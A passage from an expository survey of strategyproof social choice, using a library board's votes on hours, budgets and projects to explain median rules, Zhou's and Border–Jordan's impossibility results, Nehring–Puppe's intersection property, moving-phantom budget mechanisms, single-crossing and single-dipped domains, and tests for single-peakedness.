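Both procedures are strategyproof for these voters. Voting on the total and the difference is equivalent to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so the members' preferences are also separable on the new axes. Everyone votes honestly in both cases, but Ruth does better if she chooses which questions go on the ballot. Omar would prefer to rotate the axes by about 13 degrees, which brings the outcome to within 0.44 of his peak. The average of the three peaks is the same point on any axes, but averaging is not strategyproof.

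On a line, the board could defend the median because it beats every other alternative in a majority vote. The board can't defend either of the two outcomes here that way, because Ruth and Omar both prefer (0.3, 0.9) to (0.5, 1), and Omar and Ingrid both prefer (0.5, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.5).

Gershkov and colleagues report a 1984 theorem by Kim and Roush that, with Euclidean preferences, every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule works by fixing a set of perpendicular axes and deciding each axis separately. Rules that are not anonymous need not take this form. Border and Jordan describe one for two voters in which Ruth's peak marks the tip of a wedge with a fixed shape and direction, and the outcome is Omar's favourite point in the wedge. Neither voter can gain by lying, but if the wedge is narrower than a right angle, no choice of axes splits the rule into two separate votes.

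The budget procedure of the United States Congress is a practical example of choosing axes. Before 1974, Congress voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total was the sum of the amounts it approved. A 1974 law required it to vote on the total first and then divide it. Gershkov and colleagues treat this change as a 45-degree rotation of the axes, an observation they credit to Ferejohn and Krehbiel, and ask when such a rotation makes voters better off.

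They assume that each voter's loss is the squared distance from the outcome to the voter's peak, and that there are very many voters. The average peak then minimizes the total loss. Simple majority voting on any axes gives at most twice that loss. If voters' peaks on the two questions are statistically independent, then under weak conditions voting on some rotated axes does better than voting on the original questions. If the peaks on both questions also follow the same distribution, and its density is log-concave (as in a bell curve), voting on the total and the difference achieves at least 88 percent of the best possible efficiency, so the loss is at most about 14 percent above the minimum.

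Gershkov and colleagues therefore suggest that a committee that funds similar regional hospitals should settle the total first. This advice depends on the population and may fail in a small group. For the three board members, the squared distances add up to 0.75 when they vote on the two amounts and to 1 when they vote on the total and the difference. The advice also assumes that whoever designs the ballot wants to help the voters. Gershkov and colleagues note that one can use the same method to find the ballot that best serves an agenda setter.

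### When the answer to one question affects another

Suppose Ruth now sees print and e-books as partial substitutes. If the board spends too much on one, she wants it to spend less on the other. Her peak is still (0.5, 0.5), and her loss is a² + b² + 1.6ab, where a and b are print and e-book spending minus 0.5. The last term raises her loss when both amounts are too high or both are too low, and lowers it when one is too high and the other too low. Omar and Ingrid still report (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the board votes on the two amounts.

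- If Ruth reports honestly, the outcome is (0.5, 1). Then a = 0 and b = 0.5, and her loss is 0.25.
- If she reports 0.1 for print, the outcome is (0.1, 1). Then a = −0.4 and b = 0.5, and her loss is 0.16 + 0.25 − 0.32 = 0.09.

She cannot change the spending on e-books, because both of the others report 1. But she can choose any amount for print, and her best choice is 0.1 when e-books get 1. If she expected e-books to get 0, her best report for print would be 0.9. She therefore has to guess the result of the e-books vote, which a strategyproof rule should make unnecessary.

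If all three members had this loss function, voting on the total and the difference instead would be strategyproof, because the loss equals 0.9(a + b)² + 0.1(a − b)² and is therefore separable on those two quantities. Border and Jordan point out that any one quadratic preference, meaning one with a loss of this general form, is separable on suitable axes. But different voters may need different axes. If Ruth sees the two kinds of book as substitutes and Omar sees them as complements, there may be no ballot that suits both.

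Border and Jordan proved that if voters may hold any quadratic preference in which the interaction between dimensions stays below some limit, then every strategyproof and unanimous rule is dictatorial, however small the limit.

In the paper's example, one voter, Ruth, decides the spending on print and the other, Omar, decides the spending on e-books. This rule would be strategyproof if their preferences were separable.

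1. Let Ruth's loss be a² + b² + 0.2ab, with her peak at (0.5, 0.5) as before. Omar's peak is (0, 0.8), and he cares only about distance.
2. Whatever Omar reports for e-books, Ruth can bring about any amount of print. A strategyproof rule must therefore give her the best amount of print for that amount of e-books. When e-books get 0.8, this is 0.47.
3. Omar can now influence print through his report on e-books. If he reports 0.85, Ruth's best amount of print falls to 0.465. His loss, measured as squared distance, falls from 0.2209 to 0.2187, so he gains by lying.

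Omar gains only about 1 percent. The theorem requires that no one can ever gain by lying, so even a tiny possible gain violates it. In the earlier example with medians, the lie cut Ruth's loss by 64 percent, but with the weaker interaction of 0.2ab the best lie would have cut it by only 1 percent. Strong interactions give members a serious reason to misreport, but a board whose questions interact slightly could reasonably vote on them separately and accept the risk, particularly if members don't know how the others will vote.

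A preference is convex if every point on the straight line between two alternatives is at least as good as the worse of the two. On a line, convex preferences are single-peaked apart from possible ties, which is why the median is strategyproof there. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved that when the decision has more than one dimension and voters may hold any continuous and convex preference, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial. He found a similar result for voters who always want more of every public good.

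Border and Jordan's quadratic preferences are convex too, so their theorem already gives the impossibility on a much smaller domain. But they assume that a rule can choose every point. Zhou's theorem also covers rules with a smaller range, as long as the points in that range do not all lie on one line.

In 2002, Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen proved a counterpart for rules that use lotteries, which also rules out compromise. With strictly convex preferences in more than one dimension, a unanimous strategyproof rule must pick a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and adopt that voter's peak.

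A group can avoid Zhou's theorem by reducing its choice to one dimension. If the board fixes total spending on books at 1 in advance, it only has to decide how to split that total between print and e-books, and the possible splits lie on a line. A member with strictly convex preferences has single-peaked preferences along that line, even if she sees the two as substitutes. Choosing the median of the members' favourite splits is then strategyproof, provided the board fixes the total without using their reports.

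## Issues tied together by a constraint

When the board decides several questions at once, some combinations of answers may be impossible. Suppose its members agree that the library should open a café if and only if the café would cover its costs (A) and the building has room for it (B). Ruth believes both, Omar believes only A, and Ingrid believes only B.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
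| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Ingrid | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but three separate majority votes would commit the board to the inconsistent position that both conditions hold and the café should stay closed.

The board could vote only on A and B and let the third answer follow, in which case the café opens. But suppose Omar cares most about keeping it closed. If he votes no on A as well as on B, A fails by two votes to one and the café stays closed. Removing a question from the ballot keeps the result consistent, but then only members whose preferences are separable in the remaining questions can safely vote honestly.

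### Committees that have to fit together

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997), in *Voting under constraints*, studied rules for a box of alternatives from which some combinations are missing. Voters have multidimensional single-peaked preferences, and each voter's peak is a feasible alternative. Every strategyproof rule that can produce every feasible alternative is a generalized median rule on each dimension, but the winning coalitions on different dimensions must jointly satisfy the intersection property.

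Suppose the board is choosing among a café, an evening course and a children's corner, and the building has room for only two of them. Ruth wants the café and the course, Omar the course and the corner, and Ingrid the café and the corner. Each project has two supporters, so majority voting on each project approves all three.

Since nobody can ask for more than two projects, the three members can cast at most six votes. If the three quotas add up to six or less, the members can spread their votes so that every project passes. The quotas must therefore add up to at least seven. This leaves 10 of the 27 anonymous rules that were available without the constraint, and each of the 10 requires unanimity for at least one project. With 100 voters, the quotas must add up to at least 201, so the board could require 67 votes for each project. The constraint therefore favors those who want to block projects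 over those who want to fund them.

If voters have unequal power, the condition is that any three winning coalitions, one each for the café, the course and the corner, must have a member in common. All three projects could then pass only if that member had voted for all three, which no ballot allows. The board could satisfy the condition by funding a project only if Ruth and at least one other member support it.

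The assumption that everyone's peak is feasible is restrictive, as Barberà, Massó and Neme acknowledged. Suppose Ruth values the café at 3, the course at 2 and the corner at 1. Her best feasible choice is the café and the course. The café needs three votes and the others two each. Omar votes for the café and the corner, and Ingrid for the café alone. If Ruth votes honestly, only the café passes and she gets 3. If she votes for the café and the corner, both pass and she gets 4. Her preferences are not single-peaked on the feasible set, because she wants the corner if she can't have the course.

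Barberà, Massó and Neme (2000) returned to choices among sets of objects in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*. Strategyproof rules must still give each object its own committee, and the feasible sets determine how the committees depend on one another. They also found that the class of strategyproof rules can be substantially larger if each voter's value for a set is the sum of her values for its objects than if voters may hold any separable preference. For continuous scales, *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extended the 1997 characterization to feasible regions of many shapes, provided the region has as many dimensions as the space around it.

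### Describing alternatives by their properties

Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, generalized this approach to alternatives that need not lie in a box. They describe each alternative by yes/no properties, such as "at least 40 hours" or "includes a café". Each property and its negation form an issue. An alternative *y* lies between *x* and *z* if it has every property that *x* and *z* share. As before, a voter with a single-peaked preference ranks *y* above *z* whenever *y* lies between her peak and *z*.

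Under voting by issues, a voter supports a property if her peak has it, and the property wins if its supporters form a winning coalition. Nehring and Puppe proved that, if voters may hold a rich enough variety of generalized single-peaked preferences, a rule that can produce every alternative is strategyproof exactly when it is voting by issues and satisfies the intersection property.

They state the intersection property in terms of critical families. A critical family is a set of properties that no alternative has in full, although some alternative has all of them but any given one. For the café, the critical families (apart from a property and its own negation) are:

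- A, B and "stay closed"
- "open" and not A
- "open" and not B

The intersection property requires that, however we pick one winning coalition for each property in a critical family, those coalitions share a member. This condition is sufficient because, if every property in the family won, the shared member's peak would have all of them, which is impossible. It is also necessary. If some selection of coalitions had no common member, every voter would be missing from at least one of them. Each voter's peak could then have every property in the family except one whose coalition she is not in. Every property would have the support of its whole coalition and win, but no alternative has them all.

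For an anonymous rule with three voters, this reduces to conditions on sums of quotas. The quotas of a property and its negation add up to 4. The quotas in a critical family of two must add up to at least 4, and those in a critical family of three to at least 7. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the quotas for A, for B and for opening the café.

1. "Open" and not A cannot both win, so *c* + (4 − *a*) ≥ 4, which means *c* ≥ *a*. Likewise *c* ≥ *b*.
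2. A, B and "stay closed" cannot all win, so *a* + *b* + (4 − *c*) ≥ 7, which means *a* + *b* ≥ *c* + 3.
3. Since *c* ≥ *a*, step 2 gives *b* ≥ 3, and since *c* ≥ *b*, it gives *a* ≥ 3. So all three quotas are 3.

The only anonymous strategyproof rule that can produce every consistent set of answers therefore accepts each of A and B only if every voter accepts it. In the example, the rule rejects both, and the café stays closed. The same calculation shows that the rule requires unanimity for any number of voters.

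The framework also covers unrestricted preferences. If the alternatives are *x*, *y* and *z* and the properties are "is *x*", "is not *x*" and so on, no alternative lies between two others, so every ranking counts as single-peaked. With three voters, "is *x*" and "is *y*" form a critical family, so their quotas must add up to at least 4. The same holds for the other pairs, so the quotas for "is *x*", "is *y*" and "is *z*" must add up to at least 6. But "is not *x*", "is not *y*" and "is not *z*" also form a critical family, and their quotas must add up to at least 7, which requires the first three to add up to at most 5. No anonymous rule can meet both conditions, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

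### Median spaces

Any two majorities share a member, but three majorities may have no member in common. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on every issue is therefore consistent exactly when every critical family has only two properties. Nehring and Puppe show that this condition holds exactly when the alternatives form a median space, in which any three alternatives have a median, an alternative (possibly one of the three) that lies between each pair of them.

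- On a line, the median of three points is the middle one. Two properties clash only when they are of the type "at least 40 hours" and "at most 30 hours".
- On a tree, the paths that join three points in pairs have exactly one point in common, and this point is the median. The properties say which side of a given road a site is on.
- On a grid, the median takes the middle value on each dimension. It lies in the rectangle spanned by any two of the three points. For several yes/no questions, it is the majority's answer to each.

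With three voters, majority voting on every issue chooses the median of their peaks. The median rule on a line, the tree median and the coordinatewise median are therefore the same rule applied to different spaces.

A grid with some points removed can still be a median space. Suppose the board can't afford both long hours and a large book budget. Every member proposes an affordable combination of hours and budget, and the board takes the median of each. A majority proposed at least the median hours, and a majority proposed at least the median budget. Some member belongs to both majorities, and since the board can afford her proposal, it can afford the medians. With three kinds of spending, this argument can fail because three majorities may have no member in common.

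Six equally spaced points on a circle do not form a median space, because no point lies between each pair of three alternate points. Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, show that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof there if every point can be chosen. Dokow and colleagues found a strategyproof rule without a dictator for three voters on six points, when voters care only about distance from their peaks. Nehring and Puppe also allow voters who prefer a point two steps clockwise from their peak to a point one step anticlockwise, and such voters can gain by lying under that rule.

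Some spaces fall between these extremes, because only some of their alternatives have a median with every other pair. Nehring and Puppe call these quasi-median spaces, and prove that they are exactly the spaces with anonymous strategyproof rules for every number of voters. The café problem is an example, because "no to everything" has a median with any two other sets of answers. Outside median spaces, every anonymous rule requires a majority of at least two thirds for some property. According to Nehring and Puppe, efficiency also requires a median space unless the rule is dictatorial.

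### Shares of a fixed budget

Suppose the board must divide an entire grant among books, events and repairs. Ruth wants everything to go to books, Omar to events and Ingrid to repairs. Their ideal divisions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the same as the peaks in the example of the three reading rooms, so the coordinatewise median is again (0, 0, 0). That outcome was possible there, though unpopular, but the board cannot choose it here because the shares must add up to 1. Taking the medians for books and events and leaving the rest for repairs would give Ingrid her ideal division.

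Nehring and Puppe analyse a budget of this kind, with amounts in whole units. They assume that each voter's benefits add up across items and that each extra unit spent on an item brings less benefit than the one before. Even then, a rule that allows every possible division is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial. A board that wants to avoid a dictator needs to assume more about its members' preferences.

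In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues assume that a voter judges a division only by its L1 distance from her ideal, the sum of the absolute differences on all items. If Ruth's ideal is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the division (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is at distance 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. She minds a dollar too much on repairs and a dollar too little on books equally, and when two items are both short of her ideal, she doesn't care which gets the next dollar.

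### Phantoms that rise together

Freeman and colleagues found a large family of rules, which they call moving-phantom mechanisms, that are strategyproof under these preferences. With n voters, each rule has n + 1 phantom votes, which are the same for every item.

1. All phantoms start at 0, so the median of the real and phantom votes is 0 for every item.
2. The phantoms rise continuously along paths that the designer has fixed in advance, and none of them ever falls. The medians can therefore only rise.
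3. When the medians add up to 1, the phantoms stop, and the medians are the shares.

The sum of the medians rises continuously from 0 to more than 1, so it must equal 1 at some moment. If it stays at 1 for a while, no median changes, so the outcome does not depend on when the phantoms stop during that time.

Freeman and colleagues' independent markets rule spaces the phantoms evenly, starting at 0. For three voters, they are at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*, each capped at 1. In the example, every item has real votes of 0, 0 and 1, so the median of all seven votes is *t*.

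| *t* | Phantoms | Median for each item | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The independent markets mechanism is proportional in general. If six of ten voters want the whole grant spent on books, three on events and one on repairs, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With only two items, the mechanism is the uniform-phantom rule.

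The medians can also add up to more than 1. In another of Freeman and colleagues' examples, Ruth's ideal is (0, 0.5, 0.5), Omar's is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and Ingrid's is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The plain medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. Independent markets stops at *t* = 0.2 and returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

The name comes from a second way to compute the result. Each item has its own market, with the same quantity of a good on sale in each. Every voter has $1 to spend in each market and buys only if the price is below the share she wants for that item. The quantity is adjusted until the prices add up to $1, and these prices are the shares. In the last example, the quantity is 5 units. At a price of $0.40 for books, Omar and Ingrid each buy 2.5 units and Ruth buys none.

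### Why a misreport does not pay

Freeman and colleagues prove that a voter has no reason to lie, even though her report affects where the phantoms stop. They split the effect of a lie into two stages. Suppose that Ruth, in the last example, reports (0, 0, 1) instead of (0, 0.5, 0.5).

1. Hold the phantoms where they stopped when she was honest. Each item now has an ordinary median with fixed phantoms, so a lie can only leave a share where it is or move it away from her ideal. The share for events falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and her distance from the outcome rises from 0.8 to 1.
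2. The shares now add up to only 0.8, so the phantoms rise until the missing 0.2 has been restored. Even if every bit of this moved the shares towards her ideal, her distance would fall by only 0.2, back to where it started.

The outcome is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), at distance 1, so the lie leaves her worse off. In general, the second stage never has to restore more than the total movement in the first, because movements in opposite directions cancel in the sum. The phantoms all move the same way, so the shares do too, and the second stage therefore moves them by a total of exactly the amount needed.

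The proof depends on L1 distance offsetting a loss on one item against an equal gain on another. Suppose Ruth and Omar divide a grant, and their ideals are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The independent markets mechanism gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If Ruth reports (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), it gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Her L1 distance is 0.2 both times, but her Euclidean distance falls from 0.14 to 0.12. A member who minds one large deviation more than two small ones therefore has a reason to lie. This preference seems natural for budgets, so the L1 assumption is the weakest point of the method.

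### Fairness, efficiency and the average

The independent markets rule can be inefficient. Suppose Ruth's ideal is (0.8, 0, 0.2) and Omar's is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Both want 80 percent for books, but the rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is at distance 0.4 from each ideal. Both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is at distance 0.2.

Freeman and colleagues show that only one moving-phantom rule is efficient. Each of its phantoms starts rising only when the one before has reached 1. This rule minimizes the voters' total L1 distance from the outcome, which Goel and coauthors had already proved is strategyproof. But it heavily favours majorities. If 100 voters want everything for books and 99 want everything for events, books get the whole grant. A board that uses moving phantoms therefore has to choose between efficiency and proportionality.

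Freeman and colleagues left open whether other kinds of strategyproof rule exist for three or more items. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found some that are also anonymous, continuous and neutral, meaning they treat all items alike. One applies a particular moving-phantom rule, caps the largest share, for example at 60 percent, and divides the excess equally among the other items. These rules are not unanimous, since under that cap a board that agreed on 80 percent for books would get 60. But their existence shows that Moulin's theorem has no counterpart for moving phantoms.

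According to De Berg and colleagues, Brandt and coauthors proved in 2024 that no strategyproof rule is both efficient and proportional.

They also cannot come closer to the average in the worst case. The average is a natural standard of fairness because it gives each voter control over an equal part of the budget, but voters can gain by exaggerating. De Berg and colleagues prove that with m items, every strategyproof, anonymous, neutral and continuous rule sometimes returns a division at L1 distance at least (m − 1)/m from the average. For three items this distance is 2/3, so a third of the budget goes to different items than under the average. A moving-phantom rule called the ladder is never more than 2/3 from the average with three items, so on this measure the board loses nothing by considering only moving phantoms. As the number of items grows, the unavoidable difference approaches half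 of the budget.

These rules also assume that the board can divide money as finely as it likes. If the grant pays for a few whole staff posts, a share of one third may be impossible. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) uses independent markets and the efficient rule as starting points for budgets in whole units.

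## Other domains that allow strategyproof rules, and how to test for them

Moving-phantom rules are strategyproof for budget votes only because Freeman and colleagues assume that every voter measures distance in the same way. A similar assumption about voters on a line also allows additional strategyproof rules. Other domains include preferences that are not single-peaked, and in those domains some or most of Moulin's rules are no longer strategyproof.

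### Preferences that depend only on distance

Suppose the library's staffing contracts rule out anything strictly between 30 and 50 hours. A member whose peak is 38 may prefer either 30 or 50, so the board can't infer from her peak which of the two she wants. If her preferences are symmetric, she prefers 30, which is 8 hours away, to 50, which is 12 hours away. With symmetric preferences, the board can take the median of the peaks and, if it falls in the gap, round it to the nearer end.

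Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that for symmetric single-peaked preferences every strategyproof rule is a generalized median rule, possibly with gaps of this kind. The rule must switch from one end of a gap to the other exactly at the midpoint, and no fixed vote may lie inside a gap. A median of exactly 40 leaves a tie between 30 and 50, which the rule can't settle arbitrarily. If it chose 30 when all three members report 40, but 50 when Ruth reports 35 and the other two report 40, then Ruth, whose peak is 35, would report 40 to get 30. With three voters and the plain median, six ways of settling the ties at each gap are strategyproof and treat all voters alike.

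These additional rules never choose 40, even if everybody wants it, so they are useful only when some alternatives are unavailable. Massó and Moreno de Barreda found that symmetry allows no rules outside Moulin's family if the rule must be anonymous and efficient on the whole scale.

Rounding the median to the nearest permitted number of hours also gives members a reason to lie when their preferences are not symmetric. Suppose the member whose favourite is 38 would rather have too many hours than too few, and so prefers 50 to 30. If the others report 20 and 60, the median is 38, which is rounded to 30. If she reports 45 instead, the median is rounded to 50. The board can avoid this by asking each member for their favourite among the permitted hours and taking the median of the answers. Each member's preferences over the permitted hours are still single-peaked, so no one has a reason to lie.

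### Single-crossing preferences

Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, studied a domain in which both the voters and the alternatives are ordered. Preferences are single-crossing if, for any two alternatives, all the voters who prefer the left one come before all those who prefer the right one. Income tax is the standard example. If a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, every poorer voter, who gains more from redistribution, does too.

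For 30, 40 and 50 hours, these four rankings are single-crossing in the order given:

1. 30, 40, 50
2. 30, 50, 40
3. 50, 30, 40
4. 50, 40, 30

Each pair of alternatives changes places only once going down the list. The rankings are not single-peaked on any axis, because each alternative comes last in at least one of them. Conversely, some sets of single-peaked rankings are not single-crossing. With ten alternatives, a single-crossing set contains at most 46 rankings, while an axis allows 512 single-peaked ones.

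With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle of the order is always the majority winner. Saporiti proved that on a single-crossing domain that cannot be enlarged, a rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof exactly when it is a median with n − 1 phantoms, each placed on an alternative that some ranking in the domain puts first.

In the example no ranking puts 40 first, so a phantom there can let a voter gain by misreporting. Suppose the phantoms are at 40 and 50, and Ruth, Omar and Ingrid hold the first, second and fourth rankings. Their peaks are 30, 30 and 50, so the median of the five votes is 40, which is Omar's last choice. If he reports the fourth ranking instead, the median is 50, which he prefers.

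Saporiti's proof shows why the outcome must be a possible favourite. Suppose Ruth's peak lies to the left of the outcome *x*, so she can move the median only to some *y* further right.

1. Some ranking Q in the domain puts *x* first. Q places *x* above Ruth's peak and Ruth's own ranking does not, so her ranking comes before Q in the order.
2. Q also places *x* above *y*. Since *y* is further right, every ranking before Q does the same, including Ruth's. She would therefore lose by moving the outcome to *y*.

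The argument doesn't depend on the shape of Ruth's own ranking. But to place the phantoms, the designer has to know which rankings people can hold, unless all the phantoms are at the two ends of the scale, which are always possible favourites.

### Single-dipped preferences and mixtures

A voter has single-dipped preferences if one point on the axis is worst for her and alternatives improve as they get further from it in either direction. Such preferences can arise when choosing a site for a prison, since few people want to live near one. Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, credit Barberà and coauthors (2012) and Manjunath (2014) with showing that a strategyproof rule on this domain can produce at most two outcomes.

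An example with two voters, Ruth and Omar, and three sites, West, Middle and East, is enough to show why. Neither voter ranks Middle first. Suppose they use a strategyproof rule that can produce all three sites. If both rank the same end first, the rule picks it, so Middle can win only if they want different ends, say West for Ruth and East for Omar.

1. Middle cannot win if either of them ranks it last. If Ruth did, she could report that she wants East and get it, which she would prefer. The same goes for Omar and West.
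2. Suppose Middle wins when both rank it second. If Ruth now moves Middle to last place, the outcome can't be West, or she would have had a reason to report this ranking before. By step 1 it can't be Middle, so it is East.
3. In the same way, if Omar ranks Middle last and Ruth ranks it second, the outcome is West.
4. Let both rank Middle last. By step 3, Ruth can get West by pretending to rank Middle second, so the outcome must already be West. By step 2, Omar can get East in the same way, so it must already be East. This is a contradiction.

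The town can still safely hold a majority vote between two sites fixed in advance.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues give dog parks, football stadiums and dance clubs as examples of facilities that attract some people and repel others. If the planner knows which voters have a peak and which have a dip, but not where the peaks and dips are, every strategyproof rule works in two steps. The voters with peaks first narrow the choice to one alternative or to two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the final choice between them can also depend on the preferences of the voters with dips.

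Suppose a dog park can go at one of five sites, numbered along a street. Ruth and Omar have dogs, and Ingrid is afraid of them. The town could use this rule:

- If both dog owners want site 2 or lower, it chooses the higher of their two peaks.
- If both want site 3 or higher, it chooses the lower of their two peaks.
- Otherwise, Ingrid decides between sites 2 and 3.

If Ruth wants site 1, Omar wants site 4 and Ingrid's worst site is 2, the park goes to site 3. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but Ingrid can never move the park by more than one site.

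The rule depends on knowing who likes dogs. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns if every voter may hold any single-peaked or single-dipped preference.

### Why good rules need something close to single-peakedness

One can also start with a good rule and work out which preferences it requires. Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010) do this in *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, without assuming any axis or tree. Their theorem has four conditions.

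- Every alternative comes first in at least one ranking in the domain.
- The domain links all the alternatives. Two alternatives are neighbours if some ranking puts them in the first two places and the domain also contains the same ranking with just these two swapped. A chain of neighbours must connect any alternative to any other.
- The number of voters is even.
- The rule is strategyproof, anonymous, unanimous and tops-only.

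Under these conditions, the neighbours form a tree and the domain is semi-single-peaked on it. On a line, this means there is a threshold, say 40 hours. Each voter's preferences fall steadily from her peak to the threshold, and she prefers the threshold to everything beyond it. Otherwise she may rank the alternatives as she likes. A member who ranks 30, 40, 60, 50, 20 fits this description, although 60 and 50 are in the wrong order for single-peakedness. The member who ranked 30, 50, 40, 20 doesn't fit it, because she prefers 50 to 40.

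The neighbours cannot form a cycle, for reasons similar to those in Schummer and Vohra's argument about the circle. Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only voters.

1. Suppose *a* and *b* are neighbours, Ruth reports *a* and Omar reports *b*. The outcome must be *a* or *b*, because otherwise Ruth, if she ranks *b* second, could report *b* and get it. Say that it is *a*.
2. If Omar changes his report from *b* to its next neighbour *c*, the outcome stays at *a*. Two of his possible rankings differ only in the order of *b* and *c*, so a change from *a* to anything else would give him a reason to lie under one of them.
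3. Repeating step 2 round the cycle, Ruth's report of *a* also wins against *z*, the alternative just before the cycle returns to *a*.
4. Now let Omar report *y*, the alternative just before *z*, and let Ruth change her report from *a* to *z*. Since *a* and *z* are neighbours, the outcome must be *a* or *z*. Since *z* and *y* are neighbours, it must be *z* or *y*. So it is *z*.
5. Moving Omar's report back round the cycle, Ruth's *z* also wins against *a*. The reports *a* and *z* therefore produce whichever one Ruth makes, so the rule is not anonymous.

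The proof extends from two voters to any even number by splitting the electorate into equal halves that vote as blocks, so it does not cover odd numbers of voters. Chatterji and Masso (2018) call this restriction "somewhat awkward", but argue that a domain with good rules only for odd numbers of voters would be too special to matter much.

Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain has such a rule for any number of voters. The rule chooses the point nearest the threshold among the voters' peaks and the paths between them. On a line, this is the median with all n − 1 phantoms at the threshold. In the library example, the threshold was the present 40 hours, which the rule kept unless everybody wanted longer hours or everybody wanted shorter hours.

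The theorem does not cover several domains that have good rules. Separable preferences over several questions fail its second condition. If Ruth changes her mind about the evening course, she reverses her ranking of every pair of outcomes that differ only in the course, not just her top two. The four single-crossing rankings of library hours fail the first condition because none of them puts 40 first. Single-dipped preferences over three or more sites in a row also fail the first condition.

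The term "close to single-peaked" also covers some very loose restrictions. On a star with six alternatives, the domain requires only that anyone whose favourite is a leaf ranks the centre second, which allows 240 of the 720 possible rankings.

### Members who fall outside the domain

A board can rarely be sure that every member's preferences are single-peaked. If one member's are not, the others still have no reason to misreport under a median rule, but she may gain by misreporting. Her incentive to do so is stronger under some rules than others.

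The member who ranks 30, 40, 60, 50, 20 can gain by misreporting under the plain median. If the others report 50 and 60, she gets 50 by being honest and 60, which she prefers, by reporting 60. If both phantoms are at 40, she gets 40 by being honest. She could still raise the outcome to 50, but she prefers 40.

The lowest-peak rule is strategyproof even for a member who ranks 30, 50, 40, 20. Nobody can raise the outcome above the lowest of the other reports, so preferences only need to fall steadily below the peak. Chatterji and colleagues prove a partial converse. Suppose an even number of voters use an anonymous strategyproof rule that always chooses somebody's peak, and the domain meets a weaker linking condition. Then the alternatives form a line, and all preferences fall steadily from the peak towards the same end of it.

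Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, compare these rules when voters may hold any preference with a single favourite. For each rule and each voter, they identify the set of preferences that would let the voter gain by lying for some reports by the others. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if, for every voter, its set contains the other's.

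For anonymous medians, the comparison depends only on the n + 1 phantoms. One rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when its interval from the lowest phantom to the highest, and its interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest, each contain the other rule's corresponding interval. Efficient rules always have their lowest and highest phantoms at the ends of the scale, so only the interval spanned by the remaining n − 1 phantoms matters.

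With three voters and a scale of 168 hours, that interval is the whole scale for the plain median, 56 to 112 for uniform phantoms, and the single point 40 when both phantoms are at 40. The plain median is therefore more manipulable than either of the other two rules, which cannot be compared with each other because 40 is not between 56 and 112. Arribillaga and Massó place the plain median among the most manipulable rules in the family for any odd number of voters of three or more.

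No anonymous and efficient rule is less manipulable than one with all its phantoms at a single point. Such rules are also obviously strategyproof, so a board might consider them if it doubts that its members' preferences are single-peaked or that its members understand the rule. However, a single member whose peak is at that point can secure it as the outcome, whatever the others want.

The criterion counts the preferences under which a voter could gain by lying, but not how often the opportunity arises or how much the voter gains. Rules that ignore the votes are the least manipulable by this standard, so the criterion works best for choosing between rules that the board already finds acceptable.

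### Testing for single-peakedness

A board that has collected only peaks has no evidence about whether preferences are single-peaked, because any list of peaks is consistent with single-peaked preferences on any axis. A member who ranks 30 first, then 50, 40 and 20, does not have single-peaked preferences, but reports 30 just as a member with single-peaked preferences might. Testing for single-peakedness requires data on how people rank the alternatives below their peak.

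If the axis is known in advance, as it is for hours, the test needs only each member's comparisons of neighbouring alternatives, not a full ranking. A member passes if, from left to right, she prefers the higher number in each pair until she reaches her peak and the lower number after that. The member above prefers 30 to 20, then 30 to 40, then 50 to 40, so she fails because her last answer returns to the higher number.

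When the alternatives have no obvious order, the board has to find the axis from full rankings. A common axis can exist only if, among any three alternatives, there is one that no voter ranks last of the three. This condition generalizes the earlier argument about three rankings with no common axis.

The triple condition rules out majority cycles, but it doesn't guarantee an axis. Suppose the board has a spare room with four possible uses.

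| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | café | exhibition | study room | children's corner |
| Omar | children's corner | exhibition | study room | café |

Every triple passes, but no order of the four options fits both Ruth's and Omar's rankings. The café and the children's corner each come last for someone, so they must be at the two ends of the axis, with the exhibition and the study room between them. Ruth's ranking requires the exhibition to be next to the café, while Omar's requires it to be next to the children's corner.

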